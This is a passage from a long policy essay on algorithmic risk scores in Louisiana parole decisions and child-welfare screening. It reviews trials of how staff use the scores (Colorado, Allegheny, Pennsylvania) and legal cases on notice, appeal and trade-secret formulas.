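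Parole also explains only part of the growth in Louisiana's prison population. The state has about 2,000 more prisoners than when Landry took office, for a total of 30,100, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana prison costs surge two years after Landry, lawmakers vote to lengthen* (2026). All 673 lost paroles, whatever their cause, would account for about a third of the increase. The state has also restricted credit for time in jail before conviction and raised the minimum share of a sentence that prisoners must serve from 35% to 85%. In June 2026 lawmakers passed a corrections budget of $816.8 million for the next fiscal year, according to *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026).

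### The case for saving the board's time

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the parole law, defended it as a way to save time. He told a Senate committee in February 2024 that unrealistic applications were taking up so many hearings that the board could not give priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. An automatic bar could in principle help those prisoners. If a board can hold only 30 hearings a month and half go to people it will refuse, removing those people lets it hear twice as many of the others.

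ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The board could still have had a backlog, because a slow board hears fewer cases while applications pile up. The number of prisoners waiting and the length of their wait would be better evidence of whether it did.

The parole figures after the law passed are stronger evidence against McMath's argument. If the rule had mainly removed hopeless applications, the number of people paroled should have held steady or risen, and the grant rate should have gone up. Instead, both fell sharply. The stricter vote and the new members may have hidden some gain in efficiency, but few, if any, of the deserving prisoners McMath wanted to help got out sooner.

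The law also does little to get low-risk prisoners heard sooner, since it requires the board, as far as possible, to schedule subsequent hearings in the order in which prisoners apply. The legislature could have let the board hear low-risk prisoners first and the others when it had time. That would have reserved time for the best candidates and still left someone like Allen a chance at parole. Some board members had already refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating before the law required it, so the law mainly restricted members who were willing to make exceptions.

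### Whether a prisoner still has a reason to try

The hope of parole gives prisoners a reason to behave and to join programmes. In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko used prison records from Georgia to test how much this matters. She describes two possible benefits of parole over fixed sentences. A board that can judge risk well keeps the most dangerous people in prison longest, and prisoners who want to leave early have to become less dangerous.

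Georgia began requiring people convicted of certain crimes to serve at least 90% of their sentences. Recidiviz, a group that works with prison data, explains a study of the change in *The consequences of Truth in Sentencing*. It compares someone convicted in December, who might be eligible for parole after a third of her sentence, with someone convicted in January, who was not. People convicted just before and just after the change should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the rule. Those under the 90% rule broke prison rules more often, completed fewer programmes and were more likely to reoffend after release. *Going Off Parole* (Kuziemko, 2007), an earlier version of the study, roughly estimated that the benefits of parole outweighed the crimes that longer imprisonment would have prevented.

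Later evidence supports this. The economist Jennifer Doleac, writing in GCN (2024), a news site for state and local officials, describes research finding that another law of this type raised the chance of returning to prison within three years by 4.8 percentage points, an increase of 23%.

Unlike Georgia's rule, Louisiana's leaves prisoners with a low rating a strong reason to behave, perhaps stronger than before, since they now need three clean years. It removes that incentive from those rated moderate or high, whose reoffending the state most wants to reduce. Louisiana built TIGER to find these people and offer them help. Alexander told reporters that prisoners around him had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. His is only one account, but it is what one would expect from Kuziemko's results. If she is right, the bar could make some prisoners more dangerous by the time their sentences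 end, when the state has to release them anyway.

A score that prisoners can lower avoids part of this problem. The federal prison system uses PATTERN, which the Department of Justice released in 2019 under the First Step Act. Its 15 inputs include static factors, such as criminal history, and dynamic ones, such as education and drug treatment. It predicts a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release. Prisoners who complete programmes can earn credits towards an earlier move to supervised release or to custody outside prison. But PATTERN also acts as a cutoff, because the credits generally count only for prisoners rated minimum or low risk, as *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2025) explains.

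Some prisoners cannot lower their scores enough to use their credits. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia describes a man whose general score fell from 68 in April 2022 to 55 a year later, which was still in the high range. Six months of further programmes did not lower it again. He calculated that completing every programme available to him would bring him only to medium before his release, so he would never be able to use his credits.

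Delorenzo therefore had little more to gain from another course than Alexander did, although only one of their tools counts courses. A prisoner's incentive to enrol depends on how much he can change his score and how far it is from the cutoff. Congress could instead reward a drop of a certain size from any starting point, which would give high-risk prisoners a reason to enrol. But that would sometimes release a man who had improved but was still dangerous before a safer man whose score could not fall further.

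## How caseworkers and parole boards use the scores, and what happens to people

Many of the rules described so far let the person deciding a case depart from the score. That person may catch the score's mistakes, but may also follow it without thinking or overrule it when it is right. Testing a model on old records cannot show which of these happens, so researchers have to study people working with the scores, ideally in a trial that randomly selects which cases come with a score.

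### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran such a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Their analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first came up for screening, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The screening team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for about 2,600 of the children but saw no score for the other 2,100. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

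Judging the results by the agency's own records is risky because staff decisions help create those records. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), a study of the AFST, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. An agency could raise the measured accuracy of its investigations just by taking further action more often.

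Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records instead. They counted six types of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report to exclude check-ups prompted by the investigation. The last column of the table gives the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Type of visit | Per 100 children, no score | Change with the score | p-value |
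|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six rates fell, but none of the changes meets the usual standard of a p-value under 0.05. The best-known result, the 21% fall in injury admissions, is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, worked out from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. (The paper prints a narrower 90% interval, which runs from a fall of 39% to a fall of 2%.)

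To get a more precise answer, Grimon and Mills combined the six types of visit into an index of harm:

H = (1/6) Σₖ (vₖ − mₖ) / sₖ

Here v is a child's number of visits of one type, and m and s are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of that number among children in the no-score group. Grimon and Mills then rescaled the index so that its standard deviation in that group was 1. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.099. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 higher on the index than other children.

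Grimon and Mills listed the six types of visit in the plan they registered before the trial, but not the method of combining them into an index. The result is weaker for a simple count of these visits, which fell by 13% (p = 0.10). The index gives a rare diagnosis of maltreatment as much weight as a common emergency visit. This is reasonable, since the rare events are better evidence of abuse, but it also lets a few children affect the result a great deal.

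Most of the apparent benefit went to such children. Without the score, 1.5% of children (roughly 31) were in the worst 1% of the index, compared with about 0.6% (roughly 16) with it. The p-value for this difference is 0.004, but this comparison was also not in the registered plan. The typical child in this group had an emergency, urgent or trauma visit every three months.

Two checks support the result. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families do not seem to have been avoiding hospitals. In about one in nine cases where a team should have seen a score, the system failed to show it. Those children did no better than the group without scores, as we would expect if the score itself made the difference.

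Hospital records also have flaws, since they include ordinary accidents and miss emotional abuse and most neglect. The agency's records showed no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but removals were so rare that the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in them. The trial therefore cannot show whether the score led to more or fewer children entering foster care.

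### Who took part and who built the tool

Only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children more often than other children, by 43 percentage points in the paper's regression table and 60 in its text. With the tool, the gap nearly disappeared. But some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. When Grimon and Mills ran the test they had registered, which used the full score instead of splitting the children into two halves, they could not distinguish the reduction from chance.

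The tool also appeared to narrow gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between Hispanic children and others, but Grimon and Mills now say that these reductions are not distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of their paper reported a highly significant reduction across these groups taken together, which they have since traced to a problem with a software command.

The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, had a larger role in the trial than suppliers normally do. Their research centre provided the scores and ran the randomisation, and the trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. A coding error by the centre overwrote the original group assignments of some children, and the economists Grimon and Mills dropped 238 of these children from the analysis. Neither economist is among the tool's developers, they registered the trial in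 advance, and a Princeton research centre paid for it. As another safeguard, the trial used hospital records that the developers had not seen.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of about 20 children, a saving of $62,500 per child. Many of those children may already have been maltreated, which would reduce the saving, but the tool would still pay for itself if it saved a quarter of the $1.25 million.

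### What the teams did with the score

Teams with the score investigated no more families than teams without it. More surprisingly, they were no more likely to investigate families with high scores. In both groups, the share of children investigated was about the same at every score.

This may be partly because the score summarises the family's past, while teams base their decisions mostly on the new allegation, which the tool does not use. The agency had also investigated 30% of the top-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

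The teams seem to have become better at choosing among families with similar scores. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had the score later suffered slightly less harm. The agency investigated neither group after that first report, so the difference probably came from which children the teams chose not to investigate. The result was similar, though less precise, for children the agency never investigated during the trial. When the teams did send a case for investigation, investigators found an existing injury in about 11% of children if the team had used the score and 6% if it had not. The investigators did not see the score, so this is a fairly independent check.

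The meeting notes give some idea of why. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the difference was about the same for words like "new" and "prior". In the earlier invented example, a team that sees a score of 18 no longer has to add up the old reports, so it can spend its few minutes asking whether the broken heating is a new problem or the one an investigator dealt with last year.

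The improvement was almost entirely in difficult cases. About half of the children had notes containing a question mark or a word such as "unclear". Access to the score lowered the index of harm by about 0.1 for these children and not at all for the rest. Long discussions and recent hospital visits, two other signs of a difficult case, gave a similar pattern.

Grimon and Mills admit that the number itself may not have mattered much, because seeing any score might have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If so, a short summary of past reports could work as well, without ranking anyone. The trial did not test this, because no group of teams received such a summary.

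### Comparing the teams with the score alone

Could the agency have done better still by letting the score decide? Colorado law ruled out testing this, since some allegations require an investigation whatever the family's history, and a high score without a suitable allegation is not a legal ground for one. Grimon and Mills simulated it instead. They ranked the children in the no-score group by the scores that the teams had not seen, and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share as in reality. They then estimated each child's harm as follows:

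| | Score would investigate | Score would dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Actual harm | Actual harm, assuming no harm from losing the visit |
| Team dismissed | Actual harm minus an assumed benefit R | Actual harm |

The assumption at the top right favours the score, because some of those children presumably benefited from the team's visit. At the bottom left, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for R. They set the minimum harm for any child at the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits, so a child who never went to hospital gains nothing from an investigation in this simulation, however large R is.

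Teams with the score still did slightly better than the score alone for any benefit up to one standard deviation, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The difference was within the margin of error, so it does not prove that staff using the score do better than the score alone. But the simulation's assumptions favored the score, and the results still showed no advantage in removing the staff. Using the score alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff investigated, with no sign that those children would have been safer.

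Grimon and Mills also considered the less drastic change of making investigation the default for high scores, as Allegheny County does. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above normal when teams lacked the score and 0.1 above when they had it. A default might have helped teams without the score, but teams that had the score had already found most of the children the default would have caught. The estimate comes from a small group of children, and a county whose staff ignore the score might benefit more from such a rule.

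### Weaker results in other counties

Maria Fitzpatrick and co-authors tested a similar tool in another agency. Grimon and Mills report that discussions were slightly shorter with the tool and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial could not show whether children were better off. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the researchers randomized which teams had the tool on which days instead of permanently assigning each family to a group. A family reported three times, with an even chance of a score each time, has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one, so the comparison groups became more and more alike.

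Fitzpatrick and her co-authors on that trial later worked with Eiermann and others on a study of transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and ignored those in the middle, and the scores seldom changed their decisions.

A team can sensibly ignore a score when a family's estimated risk is close to the average for reported families, because such a score gives the team little reason to change its mind. The transcripts also show how an agency could record a tool as "used" because staff looked at every score, even though most of the scores had no influence on what the staff did.

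The largest of these screening studies, and the hardest to interpret, is *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). It uses about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States that introduced a tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limit, the software could show scores to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan treated this as close to an experiment.

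The tool made investigation an estimated 9 to 15 percentage points less likely for children in the "low" and "medium" risk categories, depending on which other factors the analysis included. It did not appear to make investigation more likely for children at higher risk. When teams did send someone to a low-risk family, they more often chose a less intrusive assessment over a formal investigation.

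After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, but the two groups did not see the same mix of reports. To find out how much of the gap was due to the tool, the researchers needed to know how large it had been before. The paper's abstract describes this comparison, but its discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made it impossible.

The results for children are contradictory. One of the paper's tables links use of the tool to fewer repeat reports within two years, while another shows more, 56% with the tool against 51% without it. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams used the tool, at 0.36% against 0.13%, but those rates represent about 16 children and about 10. These results don't show whether the tool made children safer. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Colorado and Allegheny tools, so the study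 is not an independent evaluation of this kind of model.

The study also found that the tool's effect on decisions faded over time, even though teams seemed to consult it more often. The risk labels may also affect decisions separately from the risk itself. The screen showed "high" risk in orange and "very high" in red. Children just above that boundary were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, although their estimated risks were almost the same. However, crossing the boundary from "very low" to "low" made investigation less likely, which makes no sense as a response to risk. With four boundaries and several outcomes to test, one or two odd results could easily arise by chance.

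Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could keep the effect from fading by investigating every high-risk family unless the team gives reasons not to. They argue that the score predicts removal better than the screeners' decisions do. But the screeners were deciding whether a particular allegation justified a visit under state law, not predicting removal, and the tool had no information about the allegation. The Colorado trial is another reason for caution, because the teams there made better decisions without investigating more high scorers.

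### Showing the score after an investigation starts

All of these tools help staff decide whether to investigate. Agencies can also show a score to the people who decide what happens next, which seems to have a more direct effect.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. More of the children at the highest predicted risk then went into foster care or received services, while little changed for those at lower risk. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

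The fall in reports is encouraging, but it may have more than one cause. Some children may have been safer because the county noticed a danger it would otherwise have missed. Others may have had fewer reports only because they no longer lived with the parents people had been reporting. The Illinois and Swedish studies of removal suggest that a child can escape danger at home and still do worse in the long run. The hospital measure used in Colorado and a few years of school records would help show how the children fared.

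If a tool predicts removal, showing investigators the score also makes the prediction more likely to be self-fulfilling. Allegheny County and the Colorado agency limited this risk by hiding their scores from investigators.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states, some of which had adopted predictive tools for use during investigations. Adoption reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. The drop was concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children, contrary to the fear that such tools always increase intervention in minority families. But Haim and Vaithianathan, summarising the same study, say the tools may have increased intervention in poor families.

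An effect of 1% is too small for any caseworker to notice. It could mean that investigators made fewer mistaken findings against parents, or that they missed more real maltreatment among children the tool rated low-risk. County totals don't show which happened, and counties that adopt a tool may differ in other ways from those that don't.

| Study | How cases came to have a score | Effect on decisions | Effect on children |
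|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Chance, by household | Same number of investigations, better chosen | Less harm in hospital records |
| Fitzpatrick and co-authors | Chance, by team and day | Slightly shorter discussions | Too few data |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Time of the meeting | Fewer investigations at low risk | Contradictory |
| Baron and colleagues | Chance | More placements at the highest risk | Fewer later reports |
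| Eiermann | County adopted a tool | About 1% fewer confirmed findings | Unclear |

### The thin evidence on parole boards

Parole has no comparable set of trials. Most research on parole scores tests how well they predict, or calculates what would happen if a board followed them, as in Laqueur and Copus's New York study. Neither approach shows how board members behave when they see a score.

The main exception is a 2017 study of Pennsylvania's parole board by the criminologist Richard Berk. The board had begun to receive machine-learning forecasts of whether each prisoner, if released, would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested only for a nonviolent one, or not arrested. Berk compared decisions made with and without a forecast, in circumstances he considered close to random assignment. To estimate the effect on arrests, he used a form of regression discontinuity, which compares people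 just on either side of a boundary, on the assumption that they are nearly the same except for how officials treated them.

The forecasts did not seem to change the share of prisoners released, but they changed which prisoners the board chose. Berk concluded that, on balance, the forecasts reduced arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

In an invented example, a parole board used to release five men with a 40% chance of arrest and refuse five with a 20% chance. After seeing the forecasts, it releases the lower-risk five and refuses the others. The expected number of arrests among the released men falls from two to one, and the expected number of refused men who would not have been arrested falls from four to three. The public and the prisoners as a group are better off, but those three men, whom the board would previously have released, now stay in prison because of a forecast.

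Berk's result is promising but needs confirming in a proper trial. Nobody deliberately assigned the forecasts at random, and Berk had helped develop them. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and comparing prisoners near a boundary reveals little about those far from it. Pennsylvania's board could weigh each forecast against everything else in the file, so its experience does not support an automatic bar like Louisiana's.

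The Colorado results may not carry over to parole either. A screening team that makes a mistake may get another chance when someone reports the child again, but a parole board can make a refused prisoner wait years for another hearing. Because board members never see how he would have done outside, they also get little experience that would help them learn when to distrust a score. Parole boards do decide in groups, as the Colorado teams did, and the tool seems to have improved fairness more in larger teams, although the agency did not assign team sizes at random.

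The closest evidence comes from judges. Grimon and Mills cite research by the economist Alex Albright in which people overrode recommendations in ways that reinforced existing biases. Decision-makers who are free to depart from a score can therefore make exceptions for some people and not for others. A parole board could check for this by recording each departure and the reason for it, then comparing these records across groups.

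### When people catch a wrong score

A fault in the AFST let researchers test whether staff follow a score blindly, a habit known as automation bias. After Allegheny County introduced the tool, it discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the scores screeners saw with the ones the model should have produced.

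Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. If they had deferred blindly, they would have investigated families whose score was shown as 18 but should have been, for example, 9 as often as families correctly scored 18. The researchers also found that screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it.

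This is strong evidence that staff don't always follow the scores, but it covers only one kind of error. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the screeners could look up the records that the software had miscounted. A high score for a family with hardly any history was an obvious sign that something was wrong. If the record itself had been wrong, for example because a clerk had added another woman's jail stay to the mother's file, the screeners would have had no such warning, because they and the model would have relied on the same record.

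*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared workers at a child abuse hotline who had the same kind of score available. Senior workers were far more likely to recommend an investigation, even after allowing for the score and other features of the case. Whether a family is investigated therefore depends partly on who is on duty. The difference does not establish that the senior workers were right. They may recognise dangers that newer staff miss, or they may have become more cautious after a bad case.

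Pressure from managers can lead workers to review scores only as a formality or to manipulate them. Screeners in Allegheny County have said that incentives inside the agency affect how much they rely on the AFST. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold* reports on Megan Feely's research into how agencies use risk assessments. In a state that held workers closely to the result, some manipulated the assessment. Workers there also escalated cases involving families they probably wouldn't have considered at risk themselves. Feely found that agencies had no guidance on how to combine "a hard number" with everything else their staff knew.

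Strict rules about following the score can therefore fail in two ways. A worker who thinks the score is too high can change an answer to lower it, which hides her disagreement from anyone checking the tool. Or she can follow the score against her own judgement, and the family goes through an investigation she thinks is unnecessary. Letting her override the score with a written reason at least gives the agency a record to learn from.

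Where human review worked, staff had some basis for doubting the score. Allegheny's screeners could check the records behind it, and Colorado's teams had the caller's account, which the tool lacked. Managers in Colorado had also used examples to teach their teams what the tool left out, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, who needed an investigation whatever the score. In both places, staff could disagree with the tool without falsifying anything.

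The senior staff in Japan who disagreed with many of the national tool's scores also knew their cases well, but they were reviewing old cases and had no decisions to make. Haim and Vaithianathan report that screening teams have about 15 minutes for each referral, which leaves little time to check why a score looks odd.

Parole boards can meet these conditions when they hold a real hearing, as Louisiana's did for Alonzo Allen. But some board members had already decided to refuse parole to everyone with a moderate or high rating, so a hearing could not correct the score's effect on their decisions.

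Even an attentive board will miss a mistake that appears in both the score and the file. If a conviction on the record belongs to another man of the same name, the prisoner may be the only person in the room who knows, and he can point out the error only if he has seen the record.

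## Notice, explanation, appeal and responsibility

Suppose the mother in the AFST example never went to jail, and the two months on her file were served by another woman with the same name. Suppose also that a Louisiana prisoner, here called Joseph, has another man's parole revocation on his record. The first error raises the baby's score from 17 to 18, which makes investigation the default. The second moves Joseph from low to moderate risk, which bars him from parole. Each of them has to find out that a score exists, see what went into it and get the error corrected. If that fails, they have to challenge the tool itself and win some remedy.

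### The mother's path

Allegheny County says publicly that it uses the AFST, but it does not tell parents their scores. *Not magic*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation by Ho and Burke, describes the case of Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities. They took their baby daughter to hospital when she stopped drinking from her bottle, and the county placed her in foster care. The Hackneys wondered whether the AFST had counted their disabilities against them, but officials would not disclose any score. The tool may have made no difference, since a hospital's report of a malnourished baby could lead to an investigation at any score, but neither the Hackneys nor their lawyer can tell without seeing the number.

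The investigator who visits the home cannot tell the mother about the score either, because it is hidden from him. If the score is wrong, hiding it keeps the error from affecting his investigation as well.

She could read the county's 241-page technical report, which lists the variables. But to calculate her family's score, she would need their values for everyone on the referral, and the county could not reasonably give her another adult's addiction records.

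Even if she learned about the jail entry, she would need someone to remove it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that screeners cannot change a score, though they can report one that looks wrong. Scores do change when the underlying records change. For example, state rules require the county to delete an unfounded report after a year and 120 days, and the model can then no longer use it. But the MacArthur Foundation, summarising the ACLU's audit, lists "no mechanism to amend past data" among the tool's faults. Both accounts can be true, because correcting a record would correct the score, but the tool gives a parent no way to start the correction. She would have to persuade the jail, and the new score would affect only the next phone call.

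Allegheny County's *Parents Handbook* (2022) describes an appeal against the county's decision to accept a family for services. That decision follows the investigation and depends on its findings. Parents could show on appeal that their home is safe without anyone mentioning the score that led to the investigation.

Once an investigation has ended, the county could send each parent the score and the entries about that parent. A mother whose record wrongly lists a jail stay would then see the error. Telling parents earlier could give a violent parent time to hide evidence or frighten a child into silence, and a detailed list of inputs could expose another family member's medical history. These are reasons to delay notice and to leave some items out.

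### What the Constitution gives parents

American parents have strong rights when the state tries to take their children. The father in *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972) had lived on and off for 18 years with the mother of his three children. When she died, Illinois took the children without asking whether he was a fit parent, because its law presumed that unmarried fathers were not. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a hearing. It accepted that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination" but said this did not justify ignoring how he actually cared for them. A high risk score from an algorithm is also a presumption drawn from a category, so a state that removed children because of a score alone would probably lose in court for the same reason.

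New York let judges permanently end parental rights if the evidence against the parents was even slightly stronger than the evidence for them. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence instead. A risk score could hardly meet that standard, since only about 55% of the children with the AFST's top score went into care.

These rights apply when a court is deciding whether to take or keep a child, and by then the score has already influenced the decision to investigate. Neither case gives parents a hearing before an investigation. If the investigator finds the home safe and closes the case, a stranger has still inspected the mother's home and questioned her son, but she has no decision to appeal. If the investigator finds real danger, the judge will rule on that danger, and any mistake in the score that prompted the visit will probably make no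 difference.

A child whom the tool wrongly scores low has even less protection. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a Wisconsin county had not violated the Constitution by leaving a boy with his father despite repeated signs of abuse. The father's beatings left the boy with permanent brain damage. State law may allow some negligence claims, but the Constitution generally does not require an agency to protect a child living at home.

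### Joseph's path

Louisiana has to explain to Joseph why he cannot have a hearing, which is more than the mother gets. Calvin Alexander, for instance, learned of his rating from a letter. But according to ProPublica, Alexander cannot read or write, and he needed a fellow prisoner's help to answer the reporters' written questions.

Joseph cannot find the false revocation from a letter that gives only his rating. He has no sheet of points like the one for the federal Salient Factor Score, so he cannot see which entry put him over the boundary. Prisoners who ask may be told, as Alexander says he was, that nothing they do can change the score. A prisoner's efforts in prison may not change it, but correcting a clerical error should. Because the statute has no override, Joseph's best hope is that a records clerk agrees to check his file.

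California prisoners can contest their California Static Risk Assessment scores, but the procedure is awkward because it depends on whether software or an employee calculated the score. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the corrections department cannot change a score calculated by software, and the prisoner must appeal to the county that reported his criminal history to the state. If an employee calculated the score by hand from the same history, the prisoner can use the prison's ordinary appeals process.

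The county route can correct a false conviction. It does not help a prisoner whose record is accurate but misleading, for example because he is now too ill to commit the crimes it predicts. The county has no error to correct in his case, and the department says it cannot change the score.

A mistake in a California record can also affect later decisions. Anyone with a score of 5 is excluded from the state's community reentry programmes and, after release, is placed under "High Control" supervision. Two tools also use the score, one to recommend how severely to punish a parole violation and the other to recommend whether to end someone's parole. Parole agents can override both recommendations if they record their reasons, but an agent who does not know that the conviction belongs to someone else has no reason to do so.

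### What a parole board owes a prisoner

In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to parole. A state can create a protected expectation of release through the wording of its own law. Nebraska had done so by saying that its parole board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless it found one of several reasons not to. Even then, the board only had to let the prisoner present his case and, if it denied parole, tell him how he fell short. It did not have to identify the evidence it relied on.

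Hawaii requires its parole board to release low-risk prisoners, with exceptions. Because this rule resembles Nebraska's, a prisoner in Hawaii might have a protected interest in an accurate score. Louisiana's law instead permits parole "only if" a prisoner meets the conditions, and the state's supreme court had already held in *Bosworth v. Whitley* (1993) that Louisiana's parole laws created no expectation of release. Joseph therefore probably cannot claim even the modest rights recognized in *Greenholtz*.

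A hearing does not guarantee an explanation of the score. In *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), a man challenged the board's repeated refusals to release him. He had spent decades in prison for a crime he committed at 16. A risk tool had rated him likely to reoffend, and he argued that the board had not properly weighed his age and good behaviour, which make reoffending less likely. The board would not let him examine whether the tool took account of them.

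Massachusetts's highest court declined to decide whether using the tool had violated Rodriguez's rights. It said it could review whether the parole board had considered the required factors but not how it had considered them, according to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022). EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief asking the court to stop the board from relying on the tool until it disclosed tests on people like Rodriguez. Courts have a fair reason not to decide parole cases themselves, but a board can satisfy this kind of review by mentioning a prisoner's age in its decision, even if the score it relied on left out his age or used it wrongly.

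### When the formula is a trade secret

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on a risk score with a secret formula, though it concerns sentencing. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge should not have considered his COMPAS scores because he could not check their weights, which the developer treated as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument because Loomis could see the scores and verify the answers and public records behind them, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

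The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool treats minority offenders. These warnings are a reason for caution, but they don't give a judge a way to find out whether a particular score is wrong.

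Loomis could still check more than Joseph or the mother can. If someone had entered another man's arrest on his form, he could have pointed out the error, but he could not show that an arrest had been given too much weight.

A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district could dismiss teachers over scores from a company's confidential formula. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He reasoned that the company could keep its formula secret, but that the district might have to stop using the scores if the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible. This reasoning may not extend to most parole decisions, because most prisoners have no legal interest in getting parole comparable to teachers' interest in keeping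 their jobs.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that intellectual property law now often prevents civil rights law from working as intended, and proposes companies' own codes of conduct and whistleblower protection as part of the solution. A public agency can more simply refuse to buy a tool if it cannot show the weights to the people being scored. Allegheny County provides the AFST's weights on request, so there is no technical need to keep them secret.

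### Proving that a tool works for the people it scores

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving life sentences, had challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools because nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people. He did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. The service had known of the concern since 2000 and had kept using the tools without finding out whether it was justified.

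The ruling makes the prison service responsible for testing its tools. The service can test them on thousands of people like Ewert, which a prisoner could not do himself. The Court declared that the service had failed in its duty, but it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling did not ban the tools or lead to his release.

Under a similar duty, Louisiana would have to show that TIGER works for old and disabled prisoners and for those who have already been through treatment. Its statute requires a "validated" instrument, but validation on prisoners in general could meet that requirement without showing whether TIGER works for prisoners like Alexander.

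### Whether Louisiana changed the punishment

Joseph could also argue that Louisiana violated the US Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the opportunity for parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. On this view, Louisiana lengthened existing sentences by tying that opportunity to a score that prisoners cannot improve.

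The leading test comes from *Garner v. Jones* (2000), in which Georgia had lengthened the gap between parole hearings from three years to eight. The Supreme Court asked whether the change created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. It found no such risk on the face of the rule, partly because the board could still hold an earlier hearing if circumstances changed. Joseph has no such exception. The Court had earlier remarked, in *Warden v. Marrero* (1974), that taking parole eligibility away from people already in prison would raise a serious ex post facto question.

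In *Kyles v. Garrett* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana considered a related claim, which Clarke describes in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*. When Richard Kyles committed his crime, he needed a simple majority of a parole panel. Texas later required two thirds of the whole board and applied the rule to him. Twice he won two of the first three votes, which was enough under the old rule, but he stayed in prison. The appeals court held that his claim was not frivolous and sent it back to the lower court. It did not hold that he was right, and the decision was unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

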